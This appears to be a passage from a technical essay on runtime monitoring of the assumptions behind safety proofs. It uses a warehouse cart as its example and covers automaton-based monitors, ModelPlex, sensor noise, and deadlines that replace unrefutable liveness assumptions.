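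The proof treats "nobody locks door 3" as a consequence of how often the door opens, but a supervisor's decision not to lock a door doesn't depend on what the door would have to do later. If there is a rule against locking door 3, the engineer should state it as an assumption. That assumption is a safety property, the proof still works with it in place of A, and one simple monitor catches every violation.

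Dederichs and Weber argued in 1990 that specifications should always be machine closed, and called it an anomaly that a liveness property can implicitly rule out finite behaviour. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, a group that included the people who introduced feasibility and machine closure, replied in *Preserving Liveness* (1991). They agreed that most reasonable specifications are machine closed, but thought it neither desirable nor possible to avoid the others. Some high-level specifications are simpler without machine closure, such as one for databases whose transactions must appear to run one after another. A proof that one specification implements another also usually substitutes concrete quantities for abstract ones, which can destroy machine closure even if both original specifications have it. An engineer therefore has to check (C) for the M and A that the finished proof uses, even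 if each document behind the proof was machine closed.

### Joint and separate monitors

The lock example is an instance of a general inclusion:

cl(P ∩ Q) ⊆ cl(P) ∩ cl(Q)

It holds because a bad prefix of P or of Q is also a bad prefix of P ∩ Q. The two sides can differ, as they did for W3 and the wash-bay door, and in the extreme case one side contains every trace and the other contains none. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* contains a pair of properties that shows this, once one takes complements: "a occurs infinitely often" and "from some moment on, a never occurs". The closure of each property contains every trace, but no trace satisfies both properties, so a joint monitor can reject the pair before the first frame.

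For unions, however, taking complements in a theorem from the same work gives cl(P ∪ Q) = cl(P) ∪ cl(Q). So if a proof needs only that at least one of two assumptions holds, separate monitors can refute everything a single monitor for the union can, and the alarm should sound once both have output *false*.

A joint monitor for M and A has an advantage that does not depend on (C). Let u be a bad prefix of S, for example a finite trace that ends in a collision. If u had a continuation in M ∩ A, the proof would put it in S, which is impossible because u is a bad prefix of S. So u is also a bad prefix of M ∩ A, and the joint monitor outputs *false* no later than the frame of the collision. An alarm in that frame is useless, so the benefit comes from cases like the lock, where the joint monitor can raise the alarm earlier.

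Even if every assumption is always refutable, joint monitoring can detect a problem sooner. If we change A to "door 3 opens at least once in every 600 frames" (once a minute at ten frames per second), A is a safety property, so it equals its closure and (C) holds automatically. A monitor for A alone then detects every permanent lock, but it may take a minute, during which the cart can take the detour and hit somebody. The joint monitor still raises the alarm in the frame where the door locks.

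However, the joint monitor is larger, because it has to track combinations of states, and its alarm gives less information about the cause. If the alarm goes off after "lock", either A is false, or M is wrong and a locked door can open again, and the engineer has to find out which.

### Controllers that break their assumptions

A person wrote M and A in the lock example, but software can produce the same pattern. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, usually of the form "assumption implies guarantee". The controller can satisfy this specification by keeping the guarantee or by making the assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare making the assumption false to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

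Their technical example has an environment that makes requests r and a controller that issues grants g:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → X(¬r W g))) → □(r → X g)

Here X means "in the next frame", and ¬r W g means that no request comes until there is a grant, if there ever is one. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before a grant. It requires the controller to grant each request in the next frame. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after one request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one before a grant, and both break the assumption.

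For this controller, M ∩ A is empty, so the proof is trivially correct. The closure of A is "no request is repeated before a grant". A run with one request and no grants lies in M ∩ cl(A) and violates the guarantee, so (C) fails. On this run, a monitor for A alone would output "?" forever, because the next request and the next grant might still come. A designer can catch this failure before deployment by checking whether the guarantee still follows when cl(A) replaces A.

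One remedy that Bloem and colleagues survey, from synthesis for GR(1), does almost exactly this. GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis takes comparatively little computation. Under the remedy's stricter reading of "implies", the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This excludes the controller that never grants. But if the guarantee is only that every request *eventually* gets a grant, that controller is acceptable again, because no finite trace violates the guarantee and so the controller never breaks it before the environment breaks an assumption.

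Other remedies constrain what the controller may do to the environment:

- An *assumption-preserving* controller never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. This is close to imposing (C) on the controller as a requirement.
- A *best-effort* controller may make the assumptions impossible to fulfil after some finite trace, but only if every other controller that achieves the guarantee would have done so too.
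- *Assumption compatibility* is a test of the specification. It requires that the environment can fulfil the assumptions whatever the controller does, and it ensures that every synthesised controller is assumption-preserving.

Bloem and colleagues consider assumption compatibility rather strong, and their example shows why. The environment can keep making requests only if it receives grants, so the specification fails the compatibility test, even though a controller that grants every request in the next frame would be good.

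Chatterjee and Henzinger introduced assume-guarantee synthesis, which constructs two components together. The pair has to satisfy both specifications, so neither component can succeed by making the other fail. Each must also satisfy its own specification when paired with any replacement that meets the other's specification. The method suits two carts better than a cart and a pedestrian. None of the 11 approaches in the survey meets all four goals that Bloem and colleagues set: being correct, performing well when assumptions fail, still trying when success isn't guaranteed, and helping the environment to fulfil its assumptions.

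### When "eventually" comes with a bound

Always-refutable premises can imply that something eventually happens. For example, "no dropout lasts longer than 50 frames" implies W2. But when the set of possible frames is finite, if such premises imply that something eventually happens, they also imply a bound on how long it takes.

More exactly, let Q be a safety property over a finite set of frames, and suppose every trace in Q satisfies ◇p, where p is a condition on single frames. Then there is a number n such that p occurs within the first n frames of every trace in Q.

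Suppose there were no such n. Then for every n, some trace in Q goes n frames without p. Among the finite prefixes of traces in Q, those without p form a tree, where the children of each prefix are its extensions by one frame. The tree is infinite and each prefix has only finitely many children, so the tree has an infinite path by Kőnig's lemma. This path is a trace σ in which p never occurs. Each prefix of σ begins some trace in Q, so none is a bad prefix of Q. Because Q is a safety property, σ lies in Q, which contradicts the assumption that every trace in Q satisfies ◇p.

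This is a compactness argument in the topological sense. It applies to a whole list of premises because an intersection of safety properties is a safety property. So if a proof relies on an "eventually" for which its premises give no bound, at least one of the premises is not always refutable. If the proof is of a safety property, then by the closure result either (C) holds and the proof needs only the closure of that premise, or (C) fails and the premises may together rule out a finite event, as they did with the lock.

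The theorem doesn't give a value for n. If a finite automaton with k states generates the traces in Q, k frames are enough. A run that went k frames without p would visit some state twice, so the automaton could repeat the loop between the two visits forever without p occurring.

When an event recurs, the bound may grow from one occurrence to the next. For example, "the nth dropout lasts at most n frames" is a safety property and implies W2, but no single number bounds all dropouts. A common bound exists if the premises are the same at every moment, so that removing frames from the start of a trace in Q always leaves a trace in Q. The bound for a dropout that starts in frame 0 then applies to every later dropout.

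The restriction to finitely many possible frames is necessary. Suppose the first frame shows a number of any size, and each later frame shows one less until the display reaches 0. Any deviation is visible at once, so this is a safety property. The display always reaches 0, but there is no bound on how many frames that takes, because the first number can be arbitrarily large. Digital sensors report speeds and positions with finitely many digits, so the cart's frames meet the restriction unless they include something like a timestamp that grows without limit.

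Hidden variables can have the same effect even if the visible frames are simple. In an example by Abadi and Lamport, a machine picks a hidden number n, and a visible counter then rises from 0 and stops by the time n has counted down to 0. Each rule concerns a single step, yet the visible behaviours do not form a safety property, because the counter can't rise forever even though every finite prefix of that endless rise is possible. To exclude such cases, Abadi and Lamport require every finite piece of visible behaviour to be compatible with only finitely many hidden histories, ignoring repeated states. They use Kőnig's lemma to prove that the visible behaviours of a state machine that meets this requirement form a safety property.

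A world model can introduce an unrefutable assumption in this way without containing the word "eventually". Suppose the cart's model includes a repair timer that starts at some number when the signal drops out, counts down by one per frame, and restores the signal at 0. If the frames do not record the timer and it can start at any number, the model implies only W2 about the visible signal. If the timer can start no higher than 600, the model implies that no dropout lasts longer than 600 frames, and a single longer dropout refutes it.

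## How a monitor detects that an assumption has failed

To recognise a bad prefix, a monitor has to establish that none of its infinitely many continuations satisfies the assumption. It can't check them one by one, but it doesn't need to if a finite automaton can express the assumption. The states that the automaton may have reached after reading the prefix determine which continuations it will accept. An engineer can work out before deployment which states accept none, so the monitor only has to check whether every state the automaton may have reached is one of these.

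### From an assumption to a monitor

A Büchi automaton reads a trace frame by frame and moves between finitely many states, some of which are accepting. One frame may allow several moves, so the automaton can have several runs on the same trace. It accepts the trace if at least one run visits accepting states infinitely often. W1 to W4 each have such an automaton, but W6 doesn't, because finitely many states can't track a long-run average.

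The following steps turn an assumption A into a monitor:

1. Write A as a Büchi automaton.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts no trace. A state survives if some path from it leads to a loop that contains an accepting state.
3. Treat all the remaining states as accepting.
4. During the run, keep the set of states that the automaton may be in. At the start, these are the initial states. After each frame, they are the states that a move on this frame can reach from the previous set.
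5. When the set becomes empty, report that A is refuted.

The set is empty exactly when the frames so far form a bad prefix. Suppose the set contains a state q after a finite trace u. Step 2 kept q, so the automaton accepts some trace w from q. It therefore accepts uw, which means u has a continuation in A. Conversely, suppose some continuation uw lies in A. The automaton then has an accepting run on uw, and it accepts the rest of the trace from each state on that run. Step 2 therefore deleted none of these states, so the set after u contains the state that the run reaches after u.

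For "W1 and W2", three states are enough. The automaton is in *on* if the latest frame has a signal and in *out* if it doesn't, and it moves to *fast* for good as soon as anybody exceeds 2 m/s. Only *on* is accepting. Step 2 deletes *fast*, from which no path leads back to *on*, but keeps *out*, because the signal may return. A run could then look like this:

| Frame | Highest speed (m/s) | Signal | Possible states |
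|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | present | *on* |
| 1 | 1.5 | absent | *out* |
| 2 | 1.8 | absent | *out* |
| 3 | 2.5 | absent | none |

Step 3 removes the only difference between *on* and *out*, so one can merge them. The resulting monitor has a single state and compares each speed with 2 m/s, so it is a monitor for W1.

For W2 alone, the automaton needs only the states *on* and *out*. Both survive, and every frame allows a move from each of them, so the set never becomes empty. In general, a monitor can never refute A if the automaton from step 3 accepts every finite trace. An engineer can check this before deployment by listing the sets that can arise in step 4 (at most 2ⁿ for n states) and seeing whether any is empty.

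The construction also detects the contradiction between W3 and the assumption that the floor is wet infinitely often once the wash-bay door has opened. The automaton for both assumptions begins in *waiting*. On each dry frame it can stay there or move to *dry for good*, which has no move on a wet frame. The set therefore contains both states after a dry frame and only *waiting* after a wet one. When the door opens, the automaton would move to a state that requires the rest of the trace to be wet infinitely often and also dry from some moment on. No trace can meet both requirements, so step 2 has deleted this state, and the set becomes empty in that frame.

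To monitor M and A jointly, one combines their automata into a single automaton whose states are pairs, with one state from each. Before step 2, the number of pairs is the number of states in one automaton times the number in the other. In the example of the locked door, step 2 deletes every pair that the combined automaton could reach after "lock", so the joint monitor raises the alarm at once.

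### Monitoring a model and a goal together

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, apply this kind of construction to a model K and a property φ at the same time. K describes how the system and its surroundings can behave, including conditions that must hold infinitely often. Their monitor keeps two sets of states. One belongs to the runs of K that fit the observations and satisfy φ, the other to the runs of K that fit the observations and violate φ. Whether these sets are empty determines the output:

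| Runs that satisfy φ | Runs that violate φ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| some remain | some remain | unknown |
| some remain | none remain | φ satisfied under the assumption |
| none remain | some remain | φ violated under the assumption |
| none remain | none remain | assumption broken |

An earlier method by Leucker also used a model to reach verdicts sooner, but it left the output undefined when the system departed from the model, which is the case that matters most for a safety proof. Let K consist of M and A, and let φ be the safety goal S. The proof shows that every run of K satisfies S, so the monitor outputs "satisfied" from before the first frame until it outputs "assumption broken". A φ that is always true would give the same outputs. Cimatti and colleagues mention this special case, in which the monitor only checks whether the system still follows its model.

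"Satisfied" and "violated" are thus conditional verdicts, and a later frame can replace either with "assumption broken". Suppose K allows at most one press of the cart's emergency button, and φ requires that nobody ever presses it. The first press violates φ. After the cart has dealt with the emergency, an operator can reset the monitor, which then evaluates φ from the current frame onwards. It now outputs "satisfied", because K allows no further press. If somebody presses the button again, it outputs "assumption broken". Restarting the monitor instead would erase its record of the first press, so it would treat a second press as the first.

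To reset, the algorithm merges the two sets, moves one frame ahead and divides the result again according to whether φ can hold from there. A remark in the paper suggests that a reset also clears the output "assumption broken". The reset can't do this in the algorithm, because merging two empty sets gives an empty set. An engineer who wants to continue after a broken assumption has to restart the monitor with a different K.

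An observation in this framework can be any statement about the current frame, including one that leaves some variables unspecified. The monitor keeps every state that fits the statement. In one test, bottles on an assembly line pass three positions, and machines add one ingredient at each of the first two. Every bottle at the last position must contain both ingredients. A fault, which the monitor can't observe, makes the filling fail. In a run with a fault at step 4, the monitor with the factory model reported a violation at step 6. A monitor without the model reported it only at step 10, when the bottle had reached the last position.

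Cimatti and colleagues also generated monitors for 55 common specification patterns, with and without the assumption that an event s occurs in at most two episodes. Eight patterns that were not monitorable became so under this assumption. One of them is □(p → ◇s), which has the same form as W2. After the second episode of s ends, the next p refutes it, because K rules out another s. For 15 patterns, the assumption allowed earlier verdicts on some traces, and for five of those patterns it did so on more than 50 of 500 random traces. However, all these traces satisfied the assumption, so the experiment measured how much a model helps with prediction, not how well the monitor detects a false model.

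The time the monitor takes to process each observation depends on the sizes of K and φ, but not on how long it has been running, and its memory use is bounded. This meets Seshia's requirement that the resources needed for checking should not grow with the record. The sets can be large, since a model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. The implementation therefore stores them as binary decision diagrams, which often represent large sets compactly.

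Other groups have built monitors from different descriptions of the environment. In 2016, Sokolsky and colleagues built monitors for the assumptions in assume-guarantee contracts, and in 2018, Ferrando and colleagues built them from abstract models of an autonomous system's environment.

### Models with infinitely many states

Temperatures, positions and speeds take infinitely many values in most models. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, extend their method to such models by representing each set of states as a formula. For example, the formula "temperature between 20 and 40 and heater on" describes infinitely many states.

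One example is a heater that should bring a tank of water to 100 degrees. Under the assumed model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees in each step if the heater is on and falls by 10 to 20 if it is off, except at the limits of 0 and 100. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The monitor observes the temperature and the switch-on command, but neither the heater nor the fault. It checks whether the water always reaches 100 degrees at some point after a switch-on command. If somebody gives the command at 0 degrees and the next two readings are 20 and 10, the drop implies a fault. The fault is permanent, so the water will never reach 100 degrees, and the monitor outputs "violated under the assumption". Without the model, no finite trace could refute this property. If the readings were 0, 20 and 50 instead, the last rise of 30 degrees would be too large whether the heater was on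 or off, and the output would be "assumption broken".

The extension gives up several advantages of the finite case:

- The monitor can't delete the hopeless states in advance. After each observation, it has to call a model checker, a program that searches for a run of the model with given properties, to find out whether any of the remaining states has a permitted continuation.
- The formulas can grow without limit, so memory use is no longer bounded.
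- The search can fail. The model checkers they use find only continuations that end in a repeating loop, and in an infinite-state model every permitted continuation may be non-repeating. They can then neither find one nor prove that none exists.

Speed is also a problem. Cimatti and colleagues avoid most of the slow calls by trying faster checks first and reusing work from earlier observations, which made the final version hundreds of times faster than the first. It still took 0.9 seconds to check two properties of the heater over three observations, and the warehouse cart records nine frames in that time. They suggest using the monitor on planetary rovers, where observations are infrequent. Unlike in the 2019 experiment, the test traces broke the assumption at some point, and all five versions of the algorithm gave the same verdicts wherever they were compared.

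### Continuous motion

ModelPlex, the method by Mitsch and Platzer that derives a monitor from a verified model, does the expensive work before deployment. It starts from a hybrid program, a description that combines control decisions with differential equations for the motion. Such a program usually repeats a loop α, in which the controller picks a command and the physics then runs until the next reading. The safety proof has the form

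I → [α*]S

where I describes the permitted starting states, α* is the loop repeated any number of times, and [α*]S means that S holds after every run of α*. Assumptions about the environment, such as W1, are part of α.

The monitor compares two consecutive readings. Write x for the values in the last reading and x⁺ for those in the new one. The readings fit the model if

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

which means that at least one run of α leads from the last reading to the new one. A computer can't evaluate this formula directly, because it contains a differential equation and a search over all possible runs. ModelPlex transforms it into plain arithmetic on x and x⁺, and a theorem prover checks each step of the transformation.

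For the cart under full braking, one can do this by hand. Suppose the model assumes that the cart slows at some constant rate b of at least 2 m/s² during each frame of 0.1 seconds. If the cart starts a frame at position x and speed v and doesn't come to rest within it, then

v⁺ = v − 0.1b and x⁺ = x + 0.1v − 0.005b, for some b ≥ 2

The sensors don't measure b, but the equation for v⁺ gives b = 10(v − v⁺). Substituting this removes b and leaves the check

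v⁺ ≤ v − 0.2 and x⁺ = x + 0.05(v + v⁺)

If the brakes slip on an oily patch and the speed falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s in the first frame, the check fails. The alarm comes 0.1 seconds after braking begins, long before it is obvious that the cart won't stop within 1 metre.

Checking two consecutive readings is enough because the safety proof uses an invariant J, a condition that holds in all permitted starting states, implies S, and remains true whenever the loop α runs once. If J held at the last reading and the new reading passes the check, then J and S hold now. Each reading contains the complete state, so the set of possible states in the automaton construction has only one member, and the monitor can discard all earlier readings.

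*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) also proves what happens if a fallback controller takes over after an alarm. When the controller issues a command that the model forbids, the monitor can replace the command before it reaches the motors, and the cart stays safe. When the physics departs from the model, the monitor detects this only afterwards. The theorem for this case guarantees safety if the fallback acts from the last state that passed the check and the physics then follows the model again. These conditions aren't assured when a person starts running, because the person has already moved by the time of the alarm and may well keep running. The cart therefore needs extra distance that the theorem doesn't provide.

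Monitors were generated for five case studies: two aircraft avoiding a collision, a water tank, train control, motorway traffic and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. Each has a version with perfect sensors and actuators, one with inaccurate actuators and one with inaccurate sensors. With inaccurate sensors, the water tank's monitor contains 100 arithmetic and logical operators, and the robot's contains 10,980. Generating the robot's monitor took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. This is done once, before deployment, and afterwards the machine only has to evaluate the formula at each reading.

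### What a sensor leaves open

So far, W1 has been about recorded speeds, but the safety of the people in the warehouse depends on their actual speeds. Let A now be a set of traces of what actually happens, and let h(σ) be the set of observation sequences that the sensors may produce during a trace σ. If the sensors are perfect, h(σ) contains only one sequence. A finite sequence of observations o refutes A if no trace in A could have produced it, that is, if for every σ in A, no sequence in h(σ) begins with o.

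The automaton construction changes only in step 4, where the monitor now follows the moves for every actual frame that could have produced the current reading.

Whenever a monitor with imperfect sensors refutes an assumption, a monitor with perfect sensors would refute it too. Suppose the observations o refute an assumption A, and let u be the actual frames that produced o. If u had a continuation in A, a trace in A could have produced o, so o would not refute A. Therefore u is a bad prefix of A, and a monitor with perfect sensors would detect it. No choice of sensors can make W2 refutable, because even perfect sensors cannot refute it.

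If the speed sensor has an error of at most 0.3 m/s, somebody walking at exactly 2 m/s, as W1 allows, can produce a reading of 2.3 m/s, so only higher readings refute W1. Somebody running at 2.5 m/s violates W1 but can produce any reading from 2.2 to 2.8 m/s, so the monitor might not raise the alarm. It is certain to do so only for people faster than 2.6 m/s. A person at 2.6 m/s covers 2.6 metres while the cart brakes, and the cart rolls 1 metre in that time. Together they can close a gap of 3.6 metres, so the 3-metre margin is too short. The cart can therefore hit somebody without the monitor raising the alarm, even though its threshold is as low as the sensor error allows without false alarms.

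Using more of the record can narrow this gap. Suppose the ceiling cameras measure positions with an error of at most 0.1 metres. Anyone who respects W1 covers at most 2t metres in t seconds, and the errors at both ends add at most 0.2 metres, so a measured distance of more than 2t + 0.2 metres refutes W1. The measured average speed must therefore exceed 2.2 m/s over one second, but only 2.02 m/s over ten seconds. Longer measurements also delay detection. If somebody runs at 2.5 m/s in a straight line, the monitor is certain to detect the violation only after 0.8 seconds, and the cart needs another second to stop.

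Mitsch and Platzer found a related weakness in monitors that check two consecutive readings. If each reading has an error of at most Δ, the simplest way to allow for that error is to accept the pair whenever possible true values within Δ of the readings fit the model. Such a monitor misses slow drift because it estimates the true value afresh at each check. Over n steps, the accumulated deviation can reach 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm.

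They fix this by tracking the range of true values that fit all readings so far. Suppose the model assumes that another vehicle drives at constant speed, Δ is 0.1 m/s, and the readings are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 m/s. The pairwise check accepts them all because neighbouring readings differ by only 0.1, which sensor error can explain. The first reading restricts the true speed to between 0.9 and 1.1, the second narrows this to between 1.0 and 1.1, and the third leaves only 1.1. The fourth requires at least 1.2, so no constant speed fits all four readings. This range is again the set of states consistent with the observations, represented as an interval instead of a list.

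When a monitor accepts the readings, at least one possible history fits the model, but the true history may be a different one. Safety follows only if the controller chooses commands that are safe for every true value within the sensor's error of the reading. Mitsch and Platzer prove their guarantees for such controllers and also assume that the error never exceeds Δ.

In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With inaccurate sensors, 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted had departed from the model. The simulations did not include motorway traffic or the ground robot, which is the case most similar to the cart.

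### Lost, reordered and altered frames

Accurate readings can be disrupted on their way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions messages from a Mars rover that arrived out of order and drones whose lost telemetry led to false readings. The paper defines four kinds of disturbance: a frame is lost, two neighbouring frames swap places, a frame arrives twice, or a frame arrives with altered content. It calls a property immune to a disturbance if the verdict on the frames that arrive is always the same as the verdict on the frames the sensor sent.

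Applying this definition to three assumptions gives quite different results:

| Disturbance | W1 | No dropout lasts longer than 50 frames | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost frame | may miss a violation | may miss a violation or raise a false alarm | no change |
| Swapped frames | no change | may miss a violation or raise a false alarm | no change |
| Repeated frame | no change | may raise a false alarm | no change |
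| Altered frame | may miss a violation or raise a false alarm | may miss a violation or raise a false alarm | no change |

The monitor for W1 checks whether any frame has a speed above 2 m/s, so reordering or repeating frames doesn't affect the result. Losing a frame can hide a violation but can't create one, so an alarm remains trustworthy. The limit on dropouts depends on counting consecutive frames. If two dropouts of 30 frames are separated by a single frame with a signal and that frame is lost, the monitor counts one dropout of 60 frames and raises a false alarm. The monitor for W2 outputs "?" whatever arrives, so lost, reordered or repeated frames don't change its output.

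Altered frames make both refutable assumptions harder to check, but a limit on their number helps. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the channel alters at most l frames, then k + l frames that show a condition guarantee that at least k frames really met it. With at most two altered frames, an alarm for W1 is trustworthy once three frames show somebody above 2 m/s. Two frames would not be enough, because the channel could have altered both. The limit l covers all frames received so far, so a channel that alters one frame in a million will exceed any fixed l if the cart runs for long enough.

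The number of losses, repetitions and alterations must be limited, because enough of them can turn any non-empty finite trace into any other. Ferguson and colleagues correct an earlier theorem to this effect that was too strong. In their version, a single number of these steps suffices for any two sets of traces, but this holds only if the sets are finite, because k steps change the length of a trace by at most k.

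A second channel can also help. Suppose one channel may swap one pair of neighbouring frames, a second may alter one frame, and both deliver the same sequence of mutually exclusive readings. Then every reading except the last is certain to be correct. The last may be wrong because the first channel may have swapped that frame with the following one, while the second altered it to give the same reading.

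If the frames are numbered, the monitor can detect losses and swaps and put the frames back in order. It can treat a missing frame as an observation that allows any value for every variable, which the framework of Cimatti and colleagues permits. In the example with two dropouts of 30 frames, the missing frame may have contained a signal, so the set of possible states doesn't become empty and the monitor raises no false alarm. If the second dropout continues past 30 frames, the monitor raises the alarm 21 frames later, when that dropout alone has lasted 51 frames.

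## Replacing or supporting an assumption that no trace can refute

Better sensors and faster algorithms don't help a monitor refute W2, because a dropout that has lasted an hour may still end in the next frame. A proof that the moving cart touches nobody usually doesn't need W2, but a proof that the cart reaches the loading bay does. An engineer who needs such an assumption can replace it with a stronger one that a finite trace can refute, or keep it and add a second assumption under which a monitor could detect its failure.

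### Where unrefutable assumptions come from

Assumptions like W2 often enter a specification as a repair. A specification is unrealizable if no controller can satisfy it against every possible environment, and the designer then has to assume something about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute such assumptions automatically. Their main example is a simplified version of a hardware specification that they had found hard to analyse. A device receives the signals req and cancel, controls the signal grant, and has to follow two rules:

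- □(req → X◇grant): after every request there is a grant, in the next frame or later.
- □((cancel ∨ grant) → X¬grant): a frame with a cancel or a grant is never followed directly by a grant.

If the environment cancels in every frame, the second rule forbids all further grants, so no device can follow both rules. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss six candidate assumptions:

| | Assumption | Sufficient? | Refutable? |
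|---|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ | □¬cancel | yes | always |
| ψ₂ | □◇¬cancel | yes | never |
| ψ₃ | □(req → ◇¬cancel) | no | never |
| ψ₄ | □(req → X◇¬cancel) | yes | never |
| ψ₅ | □(req → X◇(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | yes | never |
| ψ₆ | like ψ₅, but only until the device breaks its second rule | yes | never |

ψ₃ fails because of a single frame. The device has to decide about a grant before it sees the inputs of the same frame. Suppose it starts without a grant, and the environment sends a request and no cancel. If the device grants in the second frame, the environment sends another request without a cancel and then cancels forever. The second request never gets a grant, because the device can't grant twice in a row. If the device doesn't grant in the second frame, the environment cancels from that frame on, and the first request never gets a grant. Either way, every request came in a frame without a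 cancel, so ψ₃ holds. ψ₄ prevents this by asking for a frame without a cancel *after* the request.

A finite trace can refute only ψ₁, which forbids the environment to cancel at all, so the first cancel would refute it. Any finite trace can continue without another cancel, and this continuation satisfies ψ₂ to ψ₆. But ψ₁ is also the candidate that a designer would least like to use because, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, a device built on it would ignore the cancel signal.

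An assumption that sets a numerical bound avoids both problems. "The environment never cancels in more than five consecutive frames" permits cancelling and is always refutable. It also implies ψ₂, so it is sufficient.

Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm treats the specification as a game in which the device and the environment take turns, and it builds the assumption in two parts. The safety part forbids every environment move after which the device could no longer satisfy the specification even if the environment cooperated fully. In another of their examples, a device must answer each input with an output in the next frame but must never produce two outputs in a row. If an input arrives while the output is on, the next frame would need both an output and no output. The safety part therefore assumes that no such input arrives as long as the device has made no mistake of its own, and a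 single frame can refute that assumption.

The fairness part assumes strong fairness for a selection of the remaining environment moves, meaning that a selected move happens infinitely often if it is possible infinitely often. No finite trace can refute this assumption, because a neglected move may still happen later. Finding the smallest sufficient selection is NP-hard, so the algorithm starts with all environment moves and drops them one at a time while the rest still suffice. It tests a selection by making the environment's choice random wherever a selected move is possible. A random choice that recurs forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1, so it behaves like a fair environment.

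In the example with requests and grants, the safety part of the computed assumption forbids nothing, because the environment can always stop cancelling. The assumption therefore consists entirely of the fairness part, which no finite trace can refute. However, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the safety part is enough when the specification is a safety property, which agrees with the closure result. The fairness part is needed for goals like "every request eventually gets a grant".

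There may be no weakest sufficient assumption. Suppose a device must either keep its output on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. It is enough to assume that signal 1 eventually arrives, because the device can then keep its output on. Assuming that signal 2 eventually arrives is also enough, because the device can then keep its output off. But the weaker assumption that one of the two will arrive is not enough, because the device must set its output before either signal arrives.

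### Setting a deadline

The simplest replacement for W2 is "after every dropout, the signal returns within 0.5 seconds". This deadline implies W2, so a proof that uses W2 still works with the deadline in its place. A monitor can detect every violation as soon as 0.5 seconds have passed without a signal.

The deadline also lets the cart keep driving during dropouts, which W2 alone did not. Suppose the cart drives at 1.5 m/s and people move at up to 2 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 3.5 metres per second. During a dropout of 0.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by at most 1.75 metres. With the same brakes as before, the cart then stops in 0.75 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by at most another 2.06 metres. The cart therefore has to brake whenever somebody comes within 3.81 metres.

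If the signal is still missing at the deadline, the cart can brake then, and 3.81 metres are enough for this too. The moving cart then touches nobody, even in runs where the deadline assumption is false. However, it may not arrive, because a cart that brakes in every long dropout may stand still for much of the day.

Each further second of permitted dropout costs 3.5 metres:

| Deadline (s) | Distance at which the cart must brake (m) |
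|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 5.56 |
| 2 | 9.06 |
| 5 | 19.56 |

A cart that brakes for anybody within 19.56 metres will hardly move in a busy warehouse. A short deadline, however, makes the monitor raise more alarms in runs that satisfy W2. For example, a 0.6-second dropout in an empty aisle refutes the 0.5-second deadline, even though the signal returns and nobody is in danger.

W2 has no weakest refutable replacement, so logic alone can't determine which deadline to use, and the engineer has to weigh metres against alarms. Let Q be any safety property that implies W2. Since W2 is not itself a safety property, some trace τ satisfies W2 but not Q. The set {τ} is a safety property, because every other trace differs from τ in some frame. The union of two safety properties is also a safety property, so Q ∪ {τ} is a weaker replacement that still implies W2. W2 therefore contains no largest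 safety property, although every assumption is contained in a smallest one, called its closure.

W3 and W4 have similar replacements. W3 follows from "the floor stays dry from the second hour on", and W4 follows from "no door stays shut through more than 20 requests in a row".

An engineer who can't decide on a deadline can instead have the monitor report the length of the longest dropout so far. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, extend the grades of refutability to monitors whose verdicts are not just true or false, and ask which values a finite trace can rule out. One of their examples assigns to each trace the largest value that occurs in it, or ∞ if the values grow without limit. If the values are dropout lengths, a dropout of 1.4 seconds rules out every smaller maximum and so refutes every shorter deadline. During a permanent dropout the reported length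 keeps growing, so the monitor eventually rules out any given finite maximum. But it never confirms ∞, since the signal may return in the next frame.

### Working backwards from what the system can tolerate

The 0.5-second deadline is the same for a crowded aisle and an empty one. Seshia's introspective environment modelling instead derives the assumption from what the system can handle in its current situation. The method takes a system, a specification Φ, and a sensor model describing which sequences of readings the sensors can physically produce. It looks for an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies "Ψ implies Φ" in every environment that fits the sensor model. Besides being efficient to check and failing early, Ψ should be as weak as possible.

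The real goal usually concerns things that the system can't observe, so the goal needs a substitute. For the self-driving car that passes a slow queue, the real goal is that the distance to every object stays above zero forever. Φ requires this only for objects that the sensors detect, and only for the time the car needs to stop. Each new check of Ψ then covers the next stretch of road. The substitution is sound only if Φ implies the real goal over that time. Seshia ensures this by assuming that the lidar covers the whole scene.

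The limits on sideways speed in this example come from geometry. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars at most 2 metres wide. Seshia's limit of 1 m/s for the first car in the queue allows 2 metres of sideways movement in his stopping time of 2 seconds. Constant braking takes 4 seconds, so the limit for the same 2 metres would be 0.5 m/s. Even 2 metres is too much, because two cars that are 2 metres wide and drive in the middle of adjacent lanes are 1 metre apart. Seshia wants an algorithm for this derivation because doing it by hand is tedious. Another reason to want one is that slips like these are easy to make.

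Applied to the cart, the method yields a deadline that depends on distance. If the nearest person was D metres away when the signal dropped out, the cart can keep driving at 1.5 m/s for

t = (D − 2.06) / 3.5 seconds

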